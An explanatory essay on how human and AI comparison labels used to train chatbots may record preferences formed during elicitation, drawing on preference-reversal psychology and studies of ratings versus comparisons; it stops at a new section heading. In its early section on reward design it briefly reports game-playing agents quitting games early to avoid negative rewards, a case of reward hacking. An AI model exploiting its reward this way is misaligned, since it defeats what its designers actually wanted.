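# Constructed, incomplete and context-dependent preferences in the human feedback that trains AI systems

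## What a comparison label is supposed to measure

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgement. They show a person, called an annotator, two answers to the same request and ask which is better. The annotator's recorded choice is a comparison label. The companies use many of these labels to build an automatic scorer, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

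The method rests on the assumption that an annotator's click shows which of two answers she prefers. Psychologists and economists have had reasons to doubt this since the late 1960s. People often form a preference while they are answering. The preference can shift with the elicitation, meaning the whole procedure used to obtain the judgement, and sometimes a person has no preference to report. Most of the older evidence comes from gambles, prices and surveys, so how far it applies to AI training needs checking case by case.

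### From a click to a trained system

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error against a reward, a number that a designer's program computes from the system's performance. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain why researchers gave up on writing that program for many tasks. Success is often hard to define, and a system trained on a rough definition tends to exploit it. For example, some game-playing agents learned to leave the game early to avoid negative rewards. Comparing results is easier than defining success, since someone who could not define or write good career advice can often still tell which of two pieces of advice is better. Two research groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011, and the name RLHF came later.

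*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Annotators compare or rank outputs. If several annotators judged the same output, the company combines their judgements, for instance by majority vote. It then uses the results to build a reward model, which gives a single score to any response to a request. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same labels.

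Suppose a user asks whether she should leave her job to start a business. Response A gives a plain recommendation and a short reason. Response B discusses her savings, her insurance and the market, and is less definite. A scores 8 out of 10 for directness and 4 for thoroughness, while B scores 5 and 7. An annotator who gives directness a weight of 0.6 and thoroughness a weight of 0.4 values A at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4 and B at 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, and therefore chooses A. If the annotator instead gives directness 0.4 and thoroughness 0.6, the totals are 5.6 for A and 6.2 for B, and the annotator chooses B. The responses tie at 6 when the two weights are equal.

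Neither the two qualities nor the weight reaches the reward model. It gets the text of the responses and the click, and has to work back to a score. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r for the score of a response. The probability that an annotator prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the totals above are the scores, the gap is 6.4 − 5.8 = 0.6, and the formula gives A a 65% chance of being chosen. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score would not change it.

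Training the reward model reverses this process by inferring scores from clicks. For each label, the computer takes the probability that the current scores gave to the annotator's actual click, and the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the model puts A at 65% and the annotator clicked A, the penalty is 0.44. If she clicked B, it is 1.04. The computer adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total penalty over all labels, which yields the scores that make the recorded clicks most probable.

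Much of the information in an annotator's judgment is lost before training. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert describes the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude. It ran from A far better to B far better, with no option for a tie. Other interfaces allow a tie, or take only a thumbs up or down on one response. But according to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on comparisons reduces them to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response before fitting the formula. An annotator who leaned slightly towards A and another who thought B was useless then contribute the same label.

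### The assumptions behind the score

Four assumptions let a click stand for a preference, and let a pile of clicks stand for a ranking.

- Completeness: for any two responses, the annotator prefers one or is indifferent between them. Shown A and B, she can always answer "A", "B" or "equally good" and mean it.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B, and B to some further response C, she prefers A to C.
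- Procedure invariance: equivalent ways of asking yield the same order. If she picks A over B, she also gives A the higher mark when she rates each one alone.
- Independence from the other options shown: putting a rambling response C on the screen does not turn her preference for A over B into a preference for B over A.

*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) uses weighing to explain procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of measuring a preference should give the same ordering. To find the heavier of two objects, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. Both methods pick out the same object, and if they didn't, we would stop treating weight as a single quantity. Choosing between two responses is like using the pan balance, and rating them one at a time is like using the sliding scale. With preferences, the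 two methods often disagree. In experiments on gambles, many people chose one gamble and then put a higher price on the other.

Lambert traces the practice of fitting one number to human preferences back to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions acts as if maximising a single quantity, expected utility. One of their conditions is also called independence, so the two are easy to confuse, but theirs concerns gambles. It requires that someone who prefers A to B also prefer a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place. A person could satisfy that condition and still change her preference between A and B when C is added as an option.

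The Bradley-Terry formula is also stricter than the four assumptions. Transitivity only requires that the responses can be ordered, whereas the formula also fixes how the gaps between their scores combine. If A beats B 65% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, the two score gaps of about 0.6 add up to 1.2, and A has to beat C about 77% of the time. The formula also cannot represent a missing preference, because it gives every response a score and therefore every pair a probability, including pairs on which the annotator had nothing to report.

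Lambert says that essentially none of the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be circular when the options get complex. This is a lecturer's summary and gives no failure rates. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, criticize the field's habits more harshly but are more careful on this point, treating the assumptions as true to varying degrees. They argue that the standard picture works tolerably when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and answer through an interface that does not distort those views. Many comparisons between a plainly good response and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions.

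The arithmetic of the example supports them. Suppose B had scored 5 for directness and 3 for thoroughness. A would win at every weight, so it would not matter where the annotator's weight came from or whether she had one. The difficulties arise when each response is better on a different quality.

### Where the weight comes from

Suppose the annotator has never considered how much directness matters in advice about quitting a job. When the question makes her consider it, she remembers a friend who dithered for years, settles on a weight of 0.6, and clicks A. Her preference is constructed, meaning that she formed it while answering. It may be sensible, and she may stand by it from then on. But she had no weight for the label to record before she was asked, and if she had remembered a friend who went bankrupt instead, she might have settled on 0.4.

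A context-dependent preference changes with the situation. The annotator's weight may be 0.6 at the end of a long shift, when short responses are welcome, and 0.4 in the morning. Or it may be 0.6 when A and B are the only responses on the screen and 0.4 when a third is shown beside them. Construction and context-dependence often go together, since a person who forms a preference while answering will draw on whatever is around her at the time. But a preference can depend on context without being newly constructed. Someone may have known for years that she wants blunt advice when she is in a hurry and careful advice otherwise.

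She may also have no settled way to trade off the two qualities, however long she thinks. Any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 seems defensible to her, and some weights in that range favour A while others favour B. Her preference is then incomplete. This differs from a tie because a slight improvement to A would break a tie, but here she would still be unable to decide. If the interface requires an answer, she will click something, and her label will look like any other in the dataset.

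Random error is a more familiar problem. An annotator with a firm weight of 0.6 prefers A, but she picks B because she misreads a sentence or hits the wrong button. Such mistakes happen in both directions, so collecting more labels averages them out. Disagreement between people is a separate problem. If one annotator has a firm weight of 0.6 and another has a firm weight of 0.4, both labels match the preferences of the people who gave them, and collecting more labels only measures the split more precisely.

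All of these can look alike in the data. Suppose a company collects 100 labels on A and B, and 65 favour A. Perhaps every annotator has a weight of 0.6, and the 35 labels for B are slips. Perhaps 65 people firmly want directness and 35 firmly want thoroughness. Perhaps everyone's weight depends on the page layout, and 65 of the labels came from the layout that favours short responses. Perhaps nobody had a weight, and 65 people clicked the response on the left. In each case, the Bradley-Terry formula fitted to this pair alone gives a score gap of about 0.6, and training then pushes the chatbot towards responses like A.

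Ghafouri and colleagues want to keep such cases apart because they call for different remedies. They accept that a constructed preference, such as an annotator picking A in 75% of contexts, can count as a weak preference, and that a company can defend training on it. They make two exceptions. The first is the non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no view on the question, so that variation in their answers reveals no underlying preference. The second is variation that follows features such as wording or the order of presentation, which the chatbot should not learn from. They also warn that apparent disagreement may be a misunderstanding. When asked which response is more "helpful", one annotator may look for information and another for emotional support. Each can be consistent while answering a different question, in which case the instruction needs to be fixed.

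### Three views of what asking does

Slovic opens his article with a story about three baseball umpires, taken from a 1990 paper by Tversky and Thaler. One umpire says he calls pitches as he sees them, another says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Each umpire corresponds to a view of elicitation. If asking reports a value, people know their preferences directly, as they know the multiplication table, and a careful question will bring out the answer. If asking can distort a value, people have preferences as they have a body temperature, but they perceive them imperfectly and may report them with a bias. If asking creates a value, the preference forms during the elicitation, and before that there was no fact for the answer to get right or wrong.

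What the company should do depends on which of these is true. If asking merely reports the weight on directness, the company can concentrate on recruiting enough annotators. If asking distorts the weight, the company should find the bias and subtract it, as one would with a thermometer that reads half a degree high. If asking creates the weight, there is no true reading to correct towards, and the company has to defend the procedure itself. Slovic and two colleagues reached this conclusion in 1993 about surveys that ask people what they would pay for cleaner air or protected wetlands. They wrote that the designers of such a survey should work as architects building a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists.

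Slovic sides with the last umpire, but only for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments. Later summaries tend to drop this limit. The user's question about her job falls within it, but a comparison between a correct date and an incorrect one does not. An annotator can therefore act like all three umpires in a single afternoon, so it is useful to know how many of a dataset's pairs fall under each description.

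How much construction matters also depends on what the company wants the label for. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which developers seldom spell out. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may provide evidence about facts, such as whether a response is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system behaves.

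If annotators extend the designers' judgement, the right weight on directness is whatever the designers think it is, and an annotator who forms a different one has made a mistake that the designers are free to overrule. If the label is evidence about what the community wants, a weight that annotators formed only when asked is poor evidence of what people wanted beforehand. The authority role is the hardest to judge. Legislators also make up their minds during debate, and nobody thinks this invalidates their votes. But most people would be troubled by a vote that depended on the layout of the ballot, and an annotator's click may be closer to that kind of vote.

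### Where human labels still enter training

All of this still matters because companies have stopped using human comparisons only for some tasks. Where a program can check the result, it now usually supplies the reward, by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible. A program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the system in training can find. The guide also acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a model that handles both images and text, describes the same division, with correctness checks where a true answer exists and learned preference models where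 none does.

No program can check whether the user should leave her job, and developers are splitting over how to grade answers to questions like this. Some have replaced the annotator with an AI judge, often guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria). The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped the conventional reward model trained on extensive human labelling. The language model now grades responses itself using rubrics, and DeepSeek says this required only a minimal set of human annotations. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) goes further and uses no human comparisons. It builds its rewards from users' requests alone, with a rubric and a few automatic checks for each request.

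An AI judge still needs a standard, and that standard tends to depend on human judgments made earlier. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trained a model to write a rubric for each question, and rewarded it when the rubric favoured the report that people had preferred. The human comparisons shaped the criteria for scoring the final system but were not used to score it directly. Even a rubric written without human comparisons has to settle the trade-off between directness and thoroughness in the running example. If it gives directness six points out of ten and thoroughness four, a person or a model has fixed the weight on directness at 0.6 for every user who asks.

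It is also hard to evaluate an AI judge without comparing its judgments to those of humans. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which one language model scored responses during training and stronger models graded the outcome. The case for trusting the stronger models rests partly on earlier findings that, on some tasks, such models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. The researchers acknowledge that judges may share biases that this design would not expose.

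Several of the largest developers still collect human comparisons. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* both list human-preference data among the material for the later training of the Gemini 3 Pro family. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic says it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model mentions preference data used during reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether the preferences came from people or other models. It also says that chats users report through the thumbs and feedback buttons may be used in training.

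Neither company discloses in its summary how much of the training depends on these labels. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) concludes that most providers rely heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. The limited disclosure makes the claim of heavy reliance difficult to verify, and DeepSeek's account shows that at least one major developer has moved a long way from relying on RLHF.

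Comparisons are now also sold as a way to evaluate models. Arena, which grew out of a public website where visitors vote on pairs of chatbot answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of starting to sell such testing to businesses, according to Lambert. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that human feedback is becoming obsolete by arguing that it remains central to evaluation, safety training and personalisation. In these areas, improving a response on one quality often makes it worse on another, as with A and B.

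## Choosing the response format: comparisons, ratings and prices

Anyone who collects judgements of AI responses must first choose a response format. An annotator could pick the better of two responses, rate each out of seven, or say how much she would pay for each. If procedure invariance held, every format would rank the same response highest, so the choice of format could depend on cost and convenience alone. The best-studied evidence against procedure invariance is the mismatch between people's choices between gambles and the prices they put on them. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when the preferred option changes systematically with the response format.

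### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets that had about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets gain about $3.95 per play on average.

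In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between the hypothetical bets in each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time, and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. Across the six pairs in the main analysis, the students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite pattern was rare, and 144 students never chose the long shot and then priced the safer bet higher.

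The reversals don't seem to have come from indifference between the bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic asked students after each choice to rate the strength of their preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average rating was 3.10 when students chose the safer bet but later priced the other bet higher, and 3.06 when they chose the safer bet and also priced it higher. This suggests that asking annotators how sure they are may not help companies weed out labels that depend on the response format.

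Asking for a selling price encourages people to name a high one, so the second experiment asked for the highest price a student would pay. Reversals became less frequent, but 46 of the 66 students in the analysis still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the opposite one. The experiment used 49 pairs of bets, enough to show which features mattered in each format. The more the long shot could lose compared with the safer bet, the more students chose the safer bet (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs), but losses made no difference to which bet got the higher price. The ratio between the two prizes correlated at 0.55 with the number of students who priced the long shot higher, but hardly at all (−0.03) with their choices.

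In the third experiment, the researchers tried to rule out carelessness. Fourteen men played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They answered every question three times and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Six of them reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet, and another five sometimes did.

The experimenter then tried to persuade 11 of the men to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after the experimenter explained how a "money pump" could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. In the money pump, the experimenter sells a man the long shot at his own high price, swaps it for the safer bet, which he prefers, buys that back at his own lower price, and starts again with a profit. It is hard to know whether the nine who gave in had discovered what they really wanted or just wanted the interview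 to end.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino in 1973, with gamblers who staked their own money, and found the same reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott openly set out to discredit the result as it applied to economics. They paid some subjects according to their answers, let people say they were indifferent, and in some sessions asked for a price without mentioning selling, in case the word prompted people to bargain out of habit. The reversals still occurred, and they were no less common when subjects played for money.

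### Which assumption fails

A reversal could occur because people's choices are circular, which would violate transitivity. It could also occur because their choices and their prices are each consistent but rank the bets differently, which would violate procedure invariance. Some economists also suspected that the payment method produced reversals. To encourage honest prices, experimenters usually drew a random offer and bought the bet if the offer reached the subject's asking price. Naming one's true price is the best policy under this rule only for people who treat compound gambles as expected utility theory requires.

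Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested these explanations in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). They avoided the payment problem by using prices only to rank the bets, and a subject played whichever bet of a pair she had priced higher. Subjects still reversed their preferences, choosing the safer bet in 74% of cases but pricing it higher in only 34%.

To separate the other two explanations, the researchers added a sure sum of money to each pair and had subjects choose between the money and each bet. Suppose, with invented figures, that a subject chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. She then chooses between each bet and $4 in cash. Her prices imply that she will take the long shot over the cash and the cash over the safer bet. There are four possibilities:

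- She does both. Her prices then agree with her cash choices, and her choices run in a circle: safer bet over long shot, long shot over cash, cash over safer bet.
- She takes the cash over either bet. She has overpriced the long shot, since she said it was worth $5 and gave it up for $4.
- She takes either bet over the cash. She has underpriced the safer bet.
- She takes the safer bet over the cash and the cash over the long shot. She has mispriced both.

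In 620 response patterns, the subject reversed her preference and the cash sum lay between her two prices. Only 10% of these were circular. The subject overpriced only the long shot in about 66%, underpriced only the safer bet in 6%, and did both in 18%. So 90% of these reversals violated procedure invariance.

People whose comparisons contain few circles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) can still rank the same options differently when they answer in another format. A company that collected only comparisons and checked them for circles would find few, and might conclude that its annotators had stable rankings.

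### Why a price favours the long shot

The 1990 paper explains the reversals with a model called contingent weighting, which Tversky and Slovic had published with Shmuel Sattath two years earlier. People combine the same attributes in every format, but the format changes how much each attribute counts. For a bet that pays x dollars with probability p and otherwise nothing, one version of the model ranks bets by

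$$V = p \times x^{\theta}$$

The exponent θ is the weight on the payoff, and it may differ between choosing and pricing. Take a safer bet with a 97% chance of $4 and a long shot with a 31% chance of $16. The two tie when

$$0.97 \times 4^{\theta} = 0.31 \times 16^{\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\ln(0.97/0.31)}{\ln(16/4)} \approx 0.82$$

If θ is 0.7 when a person chooses, the safer bet has a value of 2.56 and the long shot 2.16, so she picks the safer bet. If θ rises to 0.9 when she sets prices, the values are 3.38 and 3.76, so she prices the long shot higher. The reversal occurs whenever θ is below about 0.82 in choice and above it in pricing. In the job example, an annotator's weights on directness and thoroughness could shift between formats in the same way.

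A model that lets the weights move can fit almost any reversal after the fact, so it needs a principle for predicting which way they will move. Under one such principle, scale compatibility, an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and payoffs are both in dollars, so payoffs should count for more when people set prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic had described a similar process in 1971, in which someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts downwards for everything else, usually not far enough. A bet that wins $4 almost every time needs little adjustment, while one that wins $16 a third of the time needs a lot. In their first experiment, selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safer bets.

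If compatibility causes preference reversals, they should also occur without risk. The 1990 paper therefore includes a study in which people chose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They tended to choose the earlier payment but to put a higher price on the larger one, as the compatibility principle predicts. In related experiments, Slovic, Griffin and Tversky replaced the money prizes with prizes such as meals and cinema passes. Reversals became much less common but did not disappear, so compatibility is probably a large part of the explanation but not all of it.

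The 1988 paper also describes the prominence effect, in which people lean towards the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, and do so more when choosing than when working out an exact trade-off. In one study, people chose between two road-safety programmes, one that would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million and another that would cut them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two-thirds chose the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with the $55 million left blank, and filled in the cost that would make the two programmes equally good. Nearly all of them wrote less than $55 million, which implies that they would have preferred the cheaper programme if the other cost $55 million.

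If prominence works the same way for AI responses, annotators who believe accuracy matters most will give it more weight in comparisons than in a task that makes them trade it off against clarity. A company might well want that. But this prediction comes from work on road safety and would need to be tested on actual AI responses.

### Noise and inexperience as explanations

Perhaps people have perfectly ordinary preferences and report them carelessly. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a simple version of this idea. Suppose a subject truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and this preference governs both her choice and her prices. She misreports it with probability r when choosing and with probability s when pricing. The chance that she chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher is then

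$$p(1-r)s + (1-p)r(1-s)$$

and similar expressions cover the other three outcomes. In the first experiment, subjects chose the safer bet and also priced it higher in 8.5% of cases (call this a). They chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5% (b), made the opposite reversal in 3.1% (c), and favoured the long shot both times in 45.9% (d). Solving for p gives

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)} \approx 0.295$$

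No probability satisfies this, since p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates. In the data, one was nearly 14 times as common as the other, so carelessness of this kind can't fully explain the reversals.

A subtler account of error explains the lopsided reversals better. Nobody will ask much more than $4 for a bet that pays at most $4, but a person who is unsure what a $16 bet is worth can overprice it by much more. Butler and Loomes developed this idea in 2007. They proposed that people find a range of prices acceptable, with a wider range for the long shot, and name a price somewhere inside it. That could produce lopsided reversals without any change in weights, and the experiments described so far do not clearly separate the two explanations. For someone collecting labels, the difference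 may matter less than it seems, because a range of acceptable prices is itself a sign of incomplete preferences, and the format helps determine which price in the range gets recorded.

Plott proposed another defence of stable preferences in 1996. On his "discovered preference" view, people have coherent preferences but need practice, feedback and real stakes before their behaviour reveals them. Some evidence supports this view. When Chu and Chu actually ran the money pump on subjects in 1990, reversals quickly died out, and Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that reversals faded over repeated rounds of an auction. But a 2009 finding by Braga, Humphrey and Starmer is hard to describe as the discovery of an existing preference. They found that market experience could also produce reversals in the opposite direction, apparently because people who had watched a long shot lose several times began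 to underprice it.

Even if Plott is right, annotators are not in the situation he describes. No one buys a response from them at one price and sells it back at another, so an annotator loses nothing by favouring A in one format and B in another. Her labels resemble the answers of the inexperienced subjects, and nobody disputes that those answers were inconsistent.

### Ratings against comparisons in AI data

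AI companies, however, ask annotators for comparisons and ratings, not prices, and the research on gambles and payments gives much less reason to expect comparisons and ratings to conflict. In the study of delayed payments, subjects also rated how attractive each option was. Their ratings mostly agreed with their choices, and only 11% of the patterns reversed. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1968 that both choices and attractiveness ratings depended mainly on the probabilities in a bet, while prices depended on the payoffs. Finding out whether ratings and comparisons of AI responses disagree therefore requires data from AI feedback.

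Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Thirteen crowd workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and 13 others compared the responses in pairs, with "equal" as an option. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring response as the winner, and reported that the two formats disagreed about 60% of the time. The full results for the human annotators, in per cent of all pairs, are more informative than that figure:

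| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: response 1 | Comparison: response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Ratings: equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| **Ratings: response 1** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| **Ratings: response 2** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, about a third of the pairs in which both produced a winner.

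Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people could account for much of this. Bansal and colleagues report a figure that can help check this, though they don't use it that way. Agreement between one annotator's comparisons and the pooled verdict of three others was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Scoring the table above by the same rule gives 40.6% plus half of 45.0%, or about 63%. So ratings and comparisons from different people agreed about as well as comparisons from different people did. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the table pools several annotators on each side, which should raise agreement and may hide some effect of format. But the 60% figure, which other researchers cite as evidence that the formats conflict, does not establish a human preference reversal.

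The paper's AI annotator gives a cleaner test because GPT-3.5 answered in both formats, which rules out disagreement between people as the explanation. Its answers didn't match on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, and it picked opposite winners on 8.9%. Format therefore had a real effect on this model, roughly the same size as the 11% for delayed payments but far smaller than the gap between choices and prices for gambles.

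These results also lack the most convincing feature of the 1971 experiments, the direction of the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic knew in advance which bet was the long shot. "Response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary labels, so nobody can tell from the table whether ratings favour one kind of response and comparisons another. The paper's discussion of individual cases doesn't settle this. According to its abstract, annotators rated dense responses higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. In the main text's example, however, the annotators who compared favoured a response for being dense, and those who rated marked it down. A better experiment would have the same people answer in both formats, repeat each format to measure ordinary inconsistency, and use pairs whose strengths the researchers had identified beforehand, such as a direct response paired with a thorough one.

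The choice of format did make a practical difference once the feedback was used to train reward models. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate responses from Alpaca. Human judges then compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the rating-trained reward model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. But when human judges rated the responses one at a time, the rating-trained model produced a gain of 5 points and the comparison-trained model a gain of 4.3. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of testing favours the reward model trained in the same format. With 553 test questions, a gap of 0.7 points is too small to show that the rating test favoured either model. But the comparison-trained model's lead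 of almost six points did disappear when the test switched from comparisons to ratings, so a developer who had run only one of the tests would have been misled.

### Seeing responses together or one at a time

Moving from a comparison to a rating changes the scale, and usually the annotator also sees one response instead of two. The 1971 experiments changed both, since students chose between two bets shown together but priced each bet alone. One subject said his valuation of the long shot had changed because "it wasn't being compared with something".

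Christopher Hsee isolated this effect in experiments published in 1996 by using the same scale throughout. He asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate in isolation. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number barely affects their judgement until they see a dictionary with twice as many.

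Side-by-side judgement can be clearly better. In another of Hsee's experiments, from 1998, people who saw only one dinner set valued an intact 24-piece set more highly than a 40-piece set with nine broken pieces. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one plus seven more intact pieces, and people who saw both valued it slightly more. Something similar could happen with the two responses about leaving a job. An annotator who reads only the direct response may not notice that it omits health insurance. If she sees it next to the thorough one, the omission is obvious.

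There is also a case against side-by-side comparison. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options directly overestimate how much a difference will matter once they have only one of them, an error they called distinction bias. A chatbot user normally reads one answer and never sees the alternative, so an annotator who rates responses singly is closer to the user's position.

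Bansal and colleagues also compared ratings of responses shown in pairs with ratings of responses shown singly. The two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, again counting ties. Both used the same scale, so a plausible explanation is that seeing the two responses together changed the ratings. But they don't say whether people or a model gave these ratings, or how often either procedure would have given a different result if repeated.

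### How AI judges behave in each format

Recent experiments have gone further with AI judges, which are easy to question repeatedly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether these judges are more easily distracted when they compare two answers or when they score each one alone. They took pairs of chatbot answers and had a language model rewrite the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change any facts or correct any errors. Four open models then judged the pairs again. The rewrite changed the verdict about 35% of the time in side-by-side comparisons, and about 9% of the time when the same models scored each answer alone.

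Single scores can distinguish good responses from bad without being swayed by tone, so the low figure need not mean that they are merely insensitive to differences between responses. Tripathi and colleagues found this on 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as "reply in exactly three paragraphs". When both responses followed every rule, single scores tied 85% to 93% of the time, while comparisons tied only 2% to 7% of the time even though the judge could declare a tie. The researchers then made one response break between one and three rules and also made it more assertive. The larger judges still gave the response that followed the rules a higher single score about as reliably as before. Their comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two rules.

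I think this result is compatible with Hsee's, even though his subjects made better use of the important attribute when they saw both options. A judge can count paragraphs without seeing a second response, so in this case the comparison adds no useful information and makes the difference in tone more visible. A comparison helps more when the important attribute is hard to evaluate alone, as with an omission in career advice. Tone may also not always be a distraction. A user anxious about leaving her job may reasonably want a firm answer, so some of the 35% of changed verdicts could be defensible.

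Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found a related discrepancy. Two small OpenAI models judged 29 pairs of responses, 50 times in each format. Their average scores for the two responses in a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, but the models still picked winners when comparing the responses directly. Yagubyan reads this as a warning that a forced choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences.

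The scale may be partly responsible, because both sets of responses averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room to tell them apart. For half of the pairs, each judge gave the same verdict in at least 94% of its comparisons. Such consistency might reflect a real difference that the scores were too coarse to show, or a stable bias. Telling which would require an independent standard of quality, which the study lacks.

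All of these judges were language models, and several were small or are now old. People may be more or less distractible. The experiments are good evidence about using AI judges in place of human annotators, but they are mainly a source of hypotheses to test about human annotators.

### What speaks for each format

Comparisons suit annotators who don't share a scale. One annotator may give most responses a six and another a four, but they can still agree on which of two responses is better. Comparisons also reveal omissions and distinguish between responses that would get the same mark. But a plain comparison does not record whether both responses were excellent or both useless, and the number of pairs grows quickly as responses are added. Five responses to one question need five ratings but ten comparisons. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5 and $600 for 46,500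 comparisons, partly because they ran every comparison in both orders.

Ratings record how good a response is and allow ties without a separate option for them. The AI evidence favours ratings for criteria that a judge can check within a single response, such as whether it follows instructions. Their main weakness is calibration, because people use the scale differently and cluster their scores near the top. In Bansal and colleagues' data, about 80% of responses scored above the midpoint, so many of the ties may reflect how people use the scale more than how similar the responses are in quality.

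Prices would, in principle, measure how much better one response is in a unit that everyone understands. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that feedback about the size of a preference produced models that scored better with people or on benchmarks, and suggests asking annotators how much they would pay out of a fixed budget. But if the scale compatibility found in research on gambles carries over, annotators setting a price would give extra weight to anything in a response that is already in dollars, such as a promised saving. Economists who survey people about the value of clean water have ways to check prices that have no correct answer, such as testing whether people offer more for a larger improvement. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave such a survey to six language models. The two newest passed every theoretical check the researchers could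 score but differed on convergent validity, which is whether different measures of the same value agree. Annotators' prices could also pass the theoretical checks yet disagree with other measures of their preferences.

A company can combine formats. It can show two responses together and ask how much better one is, as Anthropic did with its eight-point scale. This keeps the advantages of comparison and records some of the strength of the preference. The company can also have the same annotators judge a sample of pairs in a second format. For the question about leaving a job, they would compare A and B side by side and later rate each alone. If B wins the comparison because it covers insurance, but A gets the higher rating because it is easier to act on, more labels in either format won't resolve the conflict. The company has to decide whether the chatbot should satisfy someone who has seen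 both answers or someone who will see only one.

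## Wording the question and choosing what appears beside each response

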